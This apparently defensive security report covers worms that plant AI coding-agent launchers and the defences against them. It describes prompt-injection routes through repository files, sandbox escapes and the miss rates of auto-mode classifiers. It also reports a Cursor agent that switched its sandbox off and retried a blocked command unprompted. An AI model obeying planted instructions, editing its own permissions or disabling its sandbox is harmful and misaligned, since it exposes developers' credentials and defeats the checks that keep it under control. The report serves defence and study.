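Around 8 June, copies of Miasma's source code began to appear on GitHub, mostly through accounts that SafeDep believes attackers had compromised. The code could add launchers for 13 AI coding tools, including Copilot, Kiro and Cline. It prioritised branches with open pull requests, where other developers were likely to look soon, and normally infected up to ten branches in each repository. If it could not send out the stolen data, it raised that limit to 30 and included private repositories. According to its documentation, several ways of spreading were untested, so the worm had done less in practice than its list of features suggests.

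In August, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported that the company Aikido had found another Shai-Hulud variant. The attackers had compromised GitHub accounts behind popular libraries, including Keyv and Cacheable. In a separate case, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release that again carried valid npm provenance.

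An old version of the worm came back in September. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that Aikido found four npm packages containing exactly the same file as an attack 111 days earlier, in May. After that attack, npm had begun to scan each new release before making it available, but the scanner missed the file even though security companies had published its hash months before. The packages also had settings that would restart the worm through Claude Code and VS Code.

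On 8 October, attackers released a malicious version of the development kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) says researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication. The service's isolation did not protect developers, because they install the kit directly on their machines.

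Later that month the software company JFrog described testmetest, a worm that had infected 42 repositories belonging to 11 real owners. Like Miasma, it used launchers for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. But for Cursor it added both a project rule and an MCP server configuration, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), so it may not have depended only on the model's compliance. The first researchers to notice the campaign thought it was a trial run on the attackers' own accounts. JFrog traced infections of real projects back to July, as ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) also reports. The worm's files were too large for GitHub's code search to index.

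In November, Aikido found a much larger campaign, which it called wfx-loot. Attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. About one in six went to a repository that the account did not own but could change as a collaborator. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the malicious program ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out their secrets. It stole tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot, among others. The program ran through build workflows rather than agents' start-up features, and nobody has reported it as a Miasma variant.

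### Victims and attackers

No one has published the number of developers whose machines ran Miasma. The available counts are of packages and repositories. SafeDep listed 123 infected repositories on 5 June and reported 123 again on 11 June, but the two sets differed. On 11 June, 86 of the original 123 were still infected, 21 were clean, and 16 had been disabled, deleted or made private. A new search found 37 more infected repositories, so at least 160 had carried the worm at some point.

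Both searches probably missed many other infected repositories, because the worm hid on branches that GitHub's search does not cover. But an infected repository may have harmed nobody if no one opened it with a vulnerable tool. In the wfx-loot case, the attackers tested 61,764 repositories, but researchers confirmed that the program ran in about 3 per cent of them. In the testmetest case, the number of victims is unknown because JFrog could not read the 27 encrypted files of stolen data it found.

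It is also unclear who ran Miasma. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the May attack on durabletask to TeamPCP. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (TechRadar, 2026) says only that TeamPCP was the most likely culprit. The June attacker used the same contributor's account, which suggests the same group but does not prove it, since criminals sell and share stolen credentials.

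The worm's code is even weaker evidence. SafeDep found that the program in the 3 June wave closely matched the one in Red Hat's packages, which makes it plausible that one operator ran both attacks. But TeamPCP had released the parent code in May, and anyone could obtain Miasma's own code from about 8 June, so a match after that date shows only which tool an attacker used. The Record's *GitHub dismissed security reports on flaws now exploited by supply-chain worm* says that copycats now use slightly different versions.

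Sources disagree about what "Miasma" refers to. Red Hat treats Miasma and Mini Shai-Hulud as two names for one kit. Sonatype's *Red Hat Cloud Services npm Packages Hijacked* uses "Miasma" only for a label that the attackers left in the repositories where they stored stolen data.

Aikido thinks wfx-loot and an earlier campaign called GhostAction were probably the work of different people, even though they had victims in common. According to Help Net Security, accounts that GhostAction had compromised in October were noticeably more likely to be compromised by wfx-loot too. In over 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker inserted its program into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind.

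## Limiting what agents may do

Miasma ran with rights that its victims' tools, tokens and accounts already had, so an agent with fewer rights would have given it less to use. Such limits can hold even after an attacker has fooled the model, if something other than the model enforces them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file only influences what the model tries to do.

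### Settings the agent cannot rewrite

AgentHopper and the file planted in a Downloads folder both got an agent to change its own settings, which let the attacker's program run. A harness can stop this by treating changes to settings differently from other edits.

Claude Code has a list of protected paths, which in Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 includes the agent's settings, its MCP configuration, the .git folder, the editor's settings and the files that run when a terminal opens. An ordinary rule that allows edits can't approve writes to these paths in advance. A project's settings also can't start a session in auto mode or bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks.

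An agent can still change protected paths in some cases. In auto mode, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions decides whether to allow the write. In bypass mode, the write goes through unchecked. For a stricter rule, an administrator or user can start a restricted session, in which the classifier can't approve such writes. Another setting blocks the agent's file tools from writing to settings files in every mode.

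The list also omits the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files at the top of a project, so a misled agent could leave instructions there for the next session through an ordinary edit. According to Elad Meged, OpenAI did protect AGENTS.md in Codex after his attack on its pipeline. Developers often ask agents to update these files, so protecting them causes more interruptions.

Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox program that uses the operating system to block writes to several of the same files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it covers repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux it builds its list of protected files only at launch, so it may miss those repositories.

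Preventing agents from changing their own permissions would disrupt little work, since few tasks require such changes. It would also remove a step that three of AgentHopper's four attacks depended on.

### What people do with approval prompts

A good approval prompt names the actual file that will change and the address that will receive data. Such a prompt would have exposed the mismatch in GhostApproval, and it takes no features away from developers. Claude Code now follows symbolic links before it applies its path rules. If the agent asks to write to an ordinary path that links to a protected one, the user gets a prompt even in auto mode.

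Even an accurate prompt helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

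The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damage than a developer would. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. Even so, the prompts in this test were accurate, and most testers approved them anyway. Fixing the misleading prompts that Adversa AI and Wiz found is necessary, but it won't protect people who would approve the same actions after seeing an accurate prompt.

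Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of single actions. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but the gap suggests that they give more thought to a few substantial questions than to a long series of small ones.

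### Keeping untrusted text out of the decision

In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. If the classifier reads an attacker's text, it could be misled in the same way as the agent.

Anthropic therefore withholds most of the conversation from the classifier. The classifier reads what the user typed and which actions the agent requests, but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so a misled agent can't persuade it to allow an action. If a planted file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address, the classifier doesn't see the file. It still sees the agent try to send secrets somewhere the user never mentioned, which is enough for it to block the action. When Anthropic gave the classifier the withheld material, it performed worse on a test of actions that overstepped the user's request.

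The review has two stages. A fast check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

| Test of auto mode | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
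| Real actions that overstepped a request | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, before and after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not given | 12% missed before, 7% after |

The 17 per cent figure represents about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

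In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Another 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

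The classifier reviews actions that the model requests, so it does not check programs that the harness starts itself, as in GitSpawn. According to Anthropic, the classifier also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md. If that includes the file in a newly cloned project, an attacker who writes the file can pass text to both the model and the classifier.

Agents that share a classifier will also tend to miss the same attack, whereas developers who review commands badly will at least make different mistakes.

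*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a stricter design that keeps untrusted text out of the planning. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and similar material. An ordinary program then carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks it from being sent anywhere the rules forbid.

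On AgentDojo, a set of tests with tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That seven-point drop is reasonable for office work, but it may be larger for a coding agent. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test can't say in advance which files it should edit. The agent has to read the code and the error message first, and an attacker may have written either one.

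Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a looser version, in which a helper agent reads untrusted material and returns only structured facts to the main agent. The risk is that the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would have trusted the original text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They relied on prompting, training or detecting hostile text, whereas CaMeL separates that text from the plan.

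Anthropic's own figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. In a prompt injection test run by the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. Someone attacking a build pipeline through public issues may well be able to make 100 attempts.

In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, in work that Anthropic commissioned. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83 per cent in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode and 19.03 per cent with Codex's safeguards off.

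These results are good news for Claude users, but they don't show that the classifier was the reason the attacks failed. The latest Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even with auto mode off, when an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded. The attackers had also tuned their text against the older Opus 4.7 rather than the models tested. And if 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent (3 ÷ 720) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. These attempts weren't independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If a given scenario either always works or never does, there are effectively only 72 results, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

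### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox restricts a command no matter who approved it, which matters most when nobody notices anything suspicious. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's red team emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like ordinary work but told Claude Code to send out cloud credentials, and the colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request had little to flag, because the user's own prompt asked for the theft. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses Claude could access could have stopped it.

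The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), an agent with open network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can escape the network limits by changing files.

Claude Code's sandbox does not provide all of this by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, in a version from June 2026:

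- The user or an administrator has to switch it on.
- Commands can write only inside the project folder, and no network address is approved in advance.
- Commands can still read most of the computer, including the usual locations of cloud keys and login keys, unless someone blocks them.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside.
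- It doesn't work on Windows, except through the Linux system that Windows can host.

With these defaults, the network limit is the main protection for credentials, and approving one wrong address can defeat it. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Cowork's sandbox had to let the agent contact Anthropic's own service. A planted file gave the agent a key to the attacker's account on that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the service's address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats each approved address as permission to use everything the site offers.

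Anthropic notes that hooks and the agent's own file tools, like MCP servers, run outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont warns its users that an agent can reach the same secret through a file tool or a shell command, and that blocking one doesn't block the other. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes this gap, because everything the agent starts then runs inside it too.

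Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Each new tool or address must be configured, and the agent can become harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine that contained the agent.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed permission. The drop may be smaller at other companies, whose developers may use different tools. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. But the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, so removing most of the routine prompts might make people pay more attention to the rest.

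### Files that other programs act on

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which Pillar Security published in July 2026, describes seven ways past the boundaries in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent never broke the sandbox itself.

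In IDEsaster and GitSpawn, editors and Git act on project files. These programs run with the developer's full rights, so an agent confined to the project folder can still affect the rest of the machine by changing the project files they read.

Cohen and colleagues group the seven failures, all laboratory findings, into four kinds. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. Some let the agent write project configuration that worked as code. Some approved commands by name without considering what their options could do. Others let the agent contact a powerful background service that was not subject to the agent's restrictions.

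Cursor and OpenAI fixed the problems in their products. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that the flaws were difficult to exploit because the user would first have to trust a malicious project or fall for a deception. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents create. Pillar's argument is stronger, because a sandbox exists for cases where the agent reads something hostile, and it makes little sense to discount a flaw for depending on such a case.

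Pillar sells software that watches for this pattern, but several of its recommendations don't require buying anything. Vendors can start with a sandbox that forbids everything and allow only what the agent needs. They can require approval when an agent changes a file that makes another program run, or run that program under the agent's restrictions. They can also record whether the user, the repository or the agent created a file, so that an editor could refuse to act automatically on files the agent created. This would take cooperation, because the editor and the agent often come from different companies.

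### Credentials, and the right to merge

Limiting credentials reduces the harm when the other defences fail. A credential can be short-lived, narrowly scoped, or both, and the two limits protect against different things.

If the months-old token in the Miasma case had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had nothing to use. But a short lifetime alone wouldn't have stopped the worm on a machine with a fresh token, because the worm reached five of one maintainer's projects in just over a minute. A token limited to one of those projects would have protected the other four.

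Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that an organisation can register an agent as a GitHub App, restrict it to selected repositories and give it tokens that expire after an hour. Erik Avakian, a former head of security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start with the credentials rather than the agents, and find out which repositories each credential can read and change.

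The cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential away from the agent and limits where the agent's changes can go. The agent sends its changes to an intermediary program, which adds the credential only after checking that they are going to the branch chosen for the session. This adds another service to run and maintain, and Anthropic warns that such custom components have tended to be the weakest part of its own systems.

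An organisation can also separate the rights to read code, propose a change and merge it into the main version. An agent that answers questions about a codebase only needs to read it, while one that fixes bugs also needs to propose changes, but a person can keep the right to merge them. GitHub can require passing tests and reviews before a merge, including approval from the people responsible for particular files.

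These controls belong on the code host, because an agent's own rules can change. Anthropic originally listed pushing to the main branch among the actions auto mode blocks. By November 2026, auto mode allowed pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one. It still blocked the agent from approving its own pull requests or merging one that no person had approved. A team that had relied on the earlier default would have lost a safeguard without changing anything, but GitHub's branch protection would still have applied.

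Review takes time, and a project with one maintainer has no second person to do it. Giving the agent its own account lets the maintainer review the agent's changes as another contributor's.

None of this limits what an agent can read within a repository. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so an agent that can read one folder can read them all. Plumb illustrates the problem with a July 2026 test by the security company Hacktron. In under 72 hours, its researchers used a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to reach an employee's Codex account, and through it the single repository that holds much of OpenAI's internal code. They opened one harmless pull request and stopped. Companies can put especially sensitive code in a separate repository, but they lose some of the convenience that led them to combine their code.

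### One change on every machine

Most of these protections are optional, and developers in a hurry may turn them off. Managed settings let an organisation make that choice for its developers. In Claude Code, an administrator can require the sandbox, stop the program from starting without it, forbid retries outside it, and disable bypass mode or auto mode. When researchers publish a new attack, an administrator can block it with one change on every machine that receives the settings.

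Administrators have only partial control over Claude Code's settings. Their choice overrides the developer's for on-or-off settings, but Claude Code combines their lists with the developer's, so a developer can add exceptions. In June 2026, an administrator could lock the list of approved network addresses, but not the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

An administrator's mistakes have the same reach. Suppose an administrator approves a file-sharing site for all 200 machines in a company because one team's build needs it. An attacker could then use the site to send stolen data from any of them, including the 190 that never needed the site. A setting that is too strict can affect just as many machines. If the administrator requires the sandbox before installing its dependencies on Linux, Claude Code won't start on any Linux machine that lacks them.

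An attacker who took over the administrator's account could switch off the sandbox on every machine. Agent settings can also contain hooks, which run programs, so the attacker might be able to start a program on each machine. Claude Code's protected paths include its stored copy of the organisation's settings, which protects the copy from a misled agent but not from someone who can change the original.

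An organisation can limit both risks by requiring a second person to approve each change and sending it to a few machines first. But both steps delay urgent fixes, so it makes sense to be stricter about changes that loosen the rules than about changes that tighten them.

Vendors have the same kind of power over their customers. Garner Health used managed settings to give auto mode to all 550 of its employees, but Anthropic made it the default for far more people with a product update. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. It increasingly runs the safety review there, so an improvement or a mistake in the review can reach everyone at once.

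### One malicious project under two sets of permissions

Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar project and accepts the trust prompt, and the project then starts the attacker's program. The developer can change 12 of the company's repositories and publish one package on npm.

In the **permissive** setup, the agent runs directly on the developer's laptop in bypass mode, as a quarter of sessions did. It has no sandbox and uses the developer's own GitHub login, which doesn't expire.

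In the **restricted** setup, the whole agent runs in a container that holds only this project. It can contact only the model service, GitHub and the company's package store, through a proxy that accepts only the session's credentials. Its GitHub token expires after an hour and can change only one branch of the developer's fork of the project. A person must approve any merge.

| What the attacker wants | Permissive | Restricted |
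|---|---|---|
| This project's files | Can read and change them | Can read and change them |
| Other projects on the laptop | Can read and change them | Out of reach |
| Cloud keys, login keys and browser data | Can copy whatever the developer's account can read | Not in the container |
| A way to send data out | Any address | Only through the three approved services, with the session's credentials |
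| The company's repositories | Can change all 12, except where GitHub requires a review | Out of reach |
| The npm package | Can publish a malicious version | No publishing token |
| A presence in later sessions | Can change the developer's machine-wide settings | Can only leave files in the project folder |
| Time to act | Until someone notices and cancels the credentials | An hour with the GitHub token, and as long as the container runs |

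In the permissive case, one careless moment could affect everyone who installs the package. In the restricted case, the attacker can damage their own project, use up some of the company's model allowance, and push a bad change to one branch, where it waits for review.

These restrictions cause small delays for the developer. Someone has to build the container and maintain the intermediary, and the agent will sometimes stop because a tool needs an address that isn't on the allowed list.

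An attack could still succeed in two ways. The reviewer may approve the bad change without reading it closely, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a much shorter text. The developer may also later open the same folder outside the container, in an ordinary editor on the laptop, which could act on whatever the attacker left behind. The developer can prevent this by deleting the folder along with the container, or by opening it only in an editor that runs inside the container.

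## Deciding which repositories to trust

A developer who reopens an old project usually sees no trust prompt, because they answered it the first time. That answer determines whether the project is allowed to start programs, and it often still applies after other people change the files.

### What a yes covers

In 2021, VS Code began prompting users to say whether they trusted the people who wrote the files. Microsoft (2021) explained that the editor can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user knows whether it came from their company, a friend or a stranger. If the user said yes, the editor would not prompt them again.

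Knowing a repository's author helps less when attackers steal authors' accounts. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* says that repositories from well-known organisations, such as Microsoft's own, are usually safe to trust. Miasma infected one of Microsoft's repositories, Azure/durabletask. The advice is right about most repositories most of the time, but it relies on the owner's record and can't account for a very recent change.

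A user's decision to trust a folder also tends to last. VS Code adds the folder to a list and trusts it and its subfolders until the user removes it. Anthropic says Claude Code saves the decision for each folder. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar arrangement in Gemini CLI, which asks once per folder, and Zed says its code editor keeps the decision across restarts.

In VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, the user can also trust a parent folder and everything inside it. This avoids many prompts for a developer who keeps all of a company's projects in one folder. But if the developer clones a stranger's project into that folder, the tool trusts it too, without showing a prompt. Microsoft suggests keeping separate parent folders for trusted and unfamiliar projects, which works as long as people put each clone in the right one.

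If the user starts Claude Code in the home directory, trust lasts only for that session, unlike in other directories. The Downloads folder, where Forever Security found its planted AGENTS.md, would be a good candidate for the same rule.

Once the user trusts a project in VS Code, its tasks, debug configurations and settings that name programs can all take effect. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the project's MCP servers can then start without a separate prompt. For servers configured outside the project, VS Code can show a separate prompt, and another if their configuration changes, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. This seems backwards, because anyone who can commit to the project can change its list of servers, while changing the user's own list requires access to the user's machine.

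### Asking again when start-up files change

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, when an update adds or changes a hook, Codex skips it until the user has reviewed it, because its definition doesn't match any hash the user has approved. Hooks from plugins go through the same review, but hooks set by an organisation's administrators do not.

A tool that reviews each definition would have helped regular contributors to the projects that Miasma infected, because it would have shown them the new hook even though they already trusted the folder.

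However, a hook's definition often just names a script in the project, and Datadog Security Labs points out that the hash does not cover the script's contents. If someone changes the script but not the definition, Codex runs the new version without another review.

Codex could include the scripts in the hash, but scripts load other files, and a hash of everything they might load would change with nearly every update. If a project receives 500 changes a year and five of them touch a hook, a server or another start-up setting, asking only about start-up settings instead of every change cuts the number of prompts from 500 to five. Fewer prompts matter because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated. Most approved them even early in a session, so asking again helps most when the prompt shows exactly what has changed.

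HostTracker describes a Claude Code command that clears the user's saved answers about project servers, so the user can review a server again after a change. This suggests that Claude Code doesn't automatically prompt the user again, at least not for every change.

Gemini CLI gives users more information before they decide whether to trust a folder. It scans the folder and lists the project's custom commands, servers, hooks, skills and changed settings. It also flags risky settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. A user who reads the list can make a better decision than one who sees only a folder name, but the list won't include hooks added later. In August 2026 Google described the whole trust feature as off by default. That seems inconsistent with Adversa AI's tests in May, which included Gemini CLI's trust prompt, so users should check the setting on their own machines.

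### Reading without running

As of December 2026, VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner instead of a dialog asking whether to trust the folder. The developer can read and edit the code but must trust the folder before running tasks, debugging the program or opening a terminal. The terminal is restricted because some command shells run files from the current folder as soon as they start. VS Code also ignores risky project settings and turns off extensions that haven't declared support for the mode.

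This default is safer than the 2021 dialog because the developer can look at a project before deciding. It would have blocked the VS Code tasks that Miasma and the fake recruiters of Contagious Interview relied on, provided the victim hadn't already trusted the folder. It can't restrict a malicious extension the user has installed. VS Code also automatically trusts some environments, such as GitHub's hosted workspaces and running containers the user connects to.

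Products differ in how they restrict agents in an untrusted folder. VS Code turns them off. Gemini CLI keeps working in what Google calls safe mode, where it ignores the project's settings and servers and asks before using any tool. Codex skips an untrusted project's configuration, hooks and rules but still loads the user's own, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*.

An agent that keeps working can still read planted text. Safe mode stops a project from starting a server directly, but the model may ask to run a command that a README suggested, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. The table compares how three designs handle different changes an attacker might make.

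| Design | The attacker adds a hook | The attacker changes a script that an approved hook calls | The attacker plants text in a README |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes for the whole folder | The hook runs | The new script runs | The agent may follow it |
| Codex's review of each hook | Codex waits for a review | The new script runs | The agent may follow it |
| VS Code's Restricted Mode | The hook doesn't run | The script doesn't run | Agents are off |

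Restricted Mode gives the strongest protection, but a developer who cloned the project to use an agent on it has to leave the mode almost immediately.

### EMBRACE and the pressure to say yes

In October 2026 Forever Security published EMBRACE, a study of the web browsers built into five products: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. All its attacks were laboratory demonstrations. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* explains that an ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can control what the address bar shows. The vendors had loosened the restrictions in their built-in browsers so that an agent could preview a project or read an open page, and one of those three protections failed in each product.

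In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page stored in a project could read files elsewhere on the disk, including login keys and publishing tokens, if the user clicked a link that the agent offered while setting up the project. In Copilot, a web page could display a false address above a fake sign-in form. In Cursor, a page could get the agent to request a command that the user couldn't see on the page. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. The Cursor attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time.

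Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports because the user had already trusted the project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable", so everyone accepts the trust prompt and it gives them no protection.

Weizman didn't measure how many people accept the prompt, but the design of VS Code supports his argument, because its users can't run an agent in a folder without trusting it. His argument applies less well to Gemini CLI and Codex, which can work in an untrusted project. He also goes too far in saying that the prompt protects nobody. In GitSpawn, Claude Code would have been safer if it had waited for the user's answer before calling Git, and someone who only wants to read a project can leave it untrusted.

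VS Code and Claude Desktop already had a check meant to keep local pages inside the project folder, but it didn't cover everything a page could start. The vendors could argue that a trusted project can read the disk anyway once the developer runs its code. But they would have had no reason to build the check if trusting a folder meant giving its pages access to the whole disk.

Anthropic declined the report Forever filed on 23 July, then accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. The two reports may have differed in ways that are not public. Help Net Security found that Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, and OpenAI had not responded to Forever's report of 27 July. Cursor and GitHub fixed their products that month.

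### Checking what enters the repository

Each developer answers a trust prompt alone, often in a hurry. Maintainers can protect all of a project's users by controlling which changes they accept, and a company can check outside projects before its developers open them. The table compares each control with cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Control | A case it could have stopped | A case it would have missed |
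|---|---|---|
| Required review of instruction files and agent settings | Miasma's launchers in Azure/durabletask | The AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder, outside any repository |
| Branch protection | AgentHopper's direct pushes | The attack on TanStack, which went through a shared cache |
| Scan for unexpected links | SymJack and GhostApproval | TrustFall, which used no links |
| Scan for files that start programs | TrustFall and Miasma | GitSpawn, whose setting never reaches the code host |
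| No secrets for outsiders' pull requests | Adversa AI's theft of a test secret from a pipeline | wfx-loot's use of collaborators' stolen accounts |

SafeDep says almost nobody reviews configuration files that can run commands. The commit that added Miasma and its launchers to mantine-datatable had a message that mentioned only dependency updates. A code host can require named people to approve any change to a listed file. The list should include instruction files, agent settings, MCP configuration and editor tasks. It should also include the file that names the reviewers, because an attacker could otherwise change the reviewers first.

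Review protects people who download the approved version, but not an agent that reads a proposed change before it is approved. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, Claude Code read the altered CLAUDE.md while reviewing the attacker's change, and the model's refusal to follow it saved the project. A pipeline can avoid that risk by loading instruction files from the main branch instead of from the proposed change. Review also doesn't help when the attacker owns the project, as in TrustFall and SymJack.

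Branch protection rules don't stop anyone who is allowed to bypass them. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code pushes from a cloud session, GitHub applies the rules to the access that the user connected, so a rule that this access can bypass doesn't block the push. Anthropic had earlier described its own intermediary as checking the branch, but by November 2026 its documentation left that check to GitHub. Someone who steals an administrator's token can also bypass any rule that the administrator can.

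Rules that cover only the main branch leave the others unprotected, and Miasma prioritized branches with open pull requests. Maintainers can't lock every branch, because developers need to push freely to their own working branches. But maintainers can protect every branch that people install or release from, and delete old branches that nobody uses.

A scan can list every link that leads out of the project or to a settings file. Few projects need such links, so the list should be short. For projects from strangers, the developer's company has to run the scan itself before anyone opens the folder.

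For Miasma, searching for the small launchers made more sense than searching for the worm itself. According to SafeDep, the main file was over 4 megabytes, while GitHub's code search stops indexing at about 384 kilobytes. The attackers also changed encryption keys between versions, which gave each version a new hash. The commit's title contained a marker that makes GitHub skip a project's automated checks, so a scan that ran only as one of those checks would probably have missed the commit. A company can avoid this by also running scans on a schedule.

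Datadog Security Labs offers a search for common start-up settings but warns that a clean result does not prove a project is safe, because the project can refer to another file or give an ordinary program an unexpected role. Datadog also reports that its own reviewing tool flagged a hackerbot-claw pull request seconds after it arrived on 27 February 2026. This is a vendor's account of one success, so it doesn't show how often the tool misses an attack.

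A project's pipeline can test an outsider's pull request in a job that holds no secrets and can't change the repository, then publish from a separate job. But an AI agent in the first job still needs a key for the model service. Aonan Guan's attacks stole such keys, so a job that reads strangers' text should have its own key with a low spending limit.

The rule has to cover issues as well as pull requests, since the attack on Cline's publishing token used an agent that read issues. The jobs also can't share a cache, or an attacker could use it to reach the release job, as in the TanStack case.

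Maintainers can also keep outsiders from starting the agent. Microsoft recommends requiring write access from whoever triggers a cloud automation, where appropriate. This rule would keep projects from using an agent to sort bug reports from the public, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who uses a collaborator's account. Gemini CLI has a setting called folder trust. When it is switched on, Gemini CLI stops with an error in a pipeline unless the maintainer has declared the folder trusted.

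### What signatures and attestations prove

A signature on a commit proves that someone used a particular key to sign it, and an attestation proves only where a package was built. Neither requires anyone to check that the code is safe, so a careless or compromised maintainer can produce valid signatures and attestations for malicious code.

*The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes another self-spreading npm campaign whose packages had valid provenance, like those in the Red Hat and TanStack cases.

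Requiring signed commits still blocks some attacks. It would have blocked Miasma's commit to mantine-datatable, which was unsigned and used the name of GitHub's automation account. It would help less if the worm were running on the maintainer's laptop with the signing key unlocked.

Attestations also help after an attack. They link a release to the version of the source it came from, so once investigators find the malicious commit, they can work out which releases to withdraw.

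### After one infected repository

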